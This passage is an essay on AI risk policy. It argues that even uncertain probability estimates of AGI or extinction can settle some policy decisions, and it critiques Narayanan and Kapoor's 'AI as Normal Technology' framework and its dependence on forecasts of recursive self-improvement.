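The objection is weaker for the arrival of AGI than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy. The objection still applies more to AGI forecasts than to benchmark forecasts, because forecasters have a record on benchmarks but none on the step from benchmarks to AGI.

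Even a very unreliable probability can settle some decisions. Suppose reasonable estimates of some danger run from 0.25% to 12%, as the middle half of the AI experts' did. All of them justify a policy with a threshold of 0.1%, and none justifies one with a threshold of 60%. Whose estimate is right matters only for policies with thresholds in between, such as the one worth adopting above 5%. A government that does nothing because it won't choose a number is still acting as if the probability were below the threshold.

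Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. These are the easiest to defend because their justification doesn't depend on how likely the danger is. But the dispute over the burden of proof is mostly about policies that have drawbacks and help only if the danger is real, and their recommendation offers little help in choosing among those.

Narayanan and Kapoor take AI seriously. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, gives no probabilities. It calls for policies that reduce uncertainty and for resilience, meaning a society that can absorb shocks from AI, and it opposes drastic measures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They still think that slow-changing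 people and organisations will limit the pace of its effects, and they want resilience to become central.

This position also depends on a forecast. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and names recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as a possible cause. Anyone who relies on the framework therefore needs some idea of how likely such a discontinuity is. Kapoor and colleagues plan to find out by regularly testing whether agents can do open-ended research. So far, expert reviewers have firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

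If reviewers began to accept such papers, someone might reasonably raise their estimate of the chance that AGI is close from 3% to 8%. The acceptances wouldn't be proof, but an 8% chance would be enough to justify spending 1 to avert a loss of 20.
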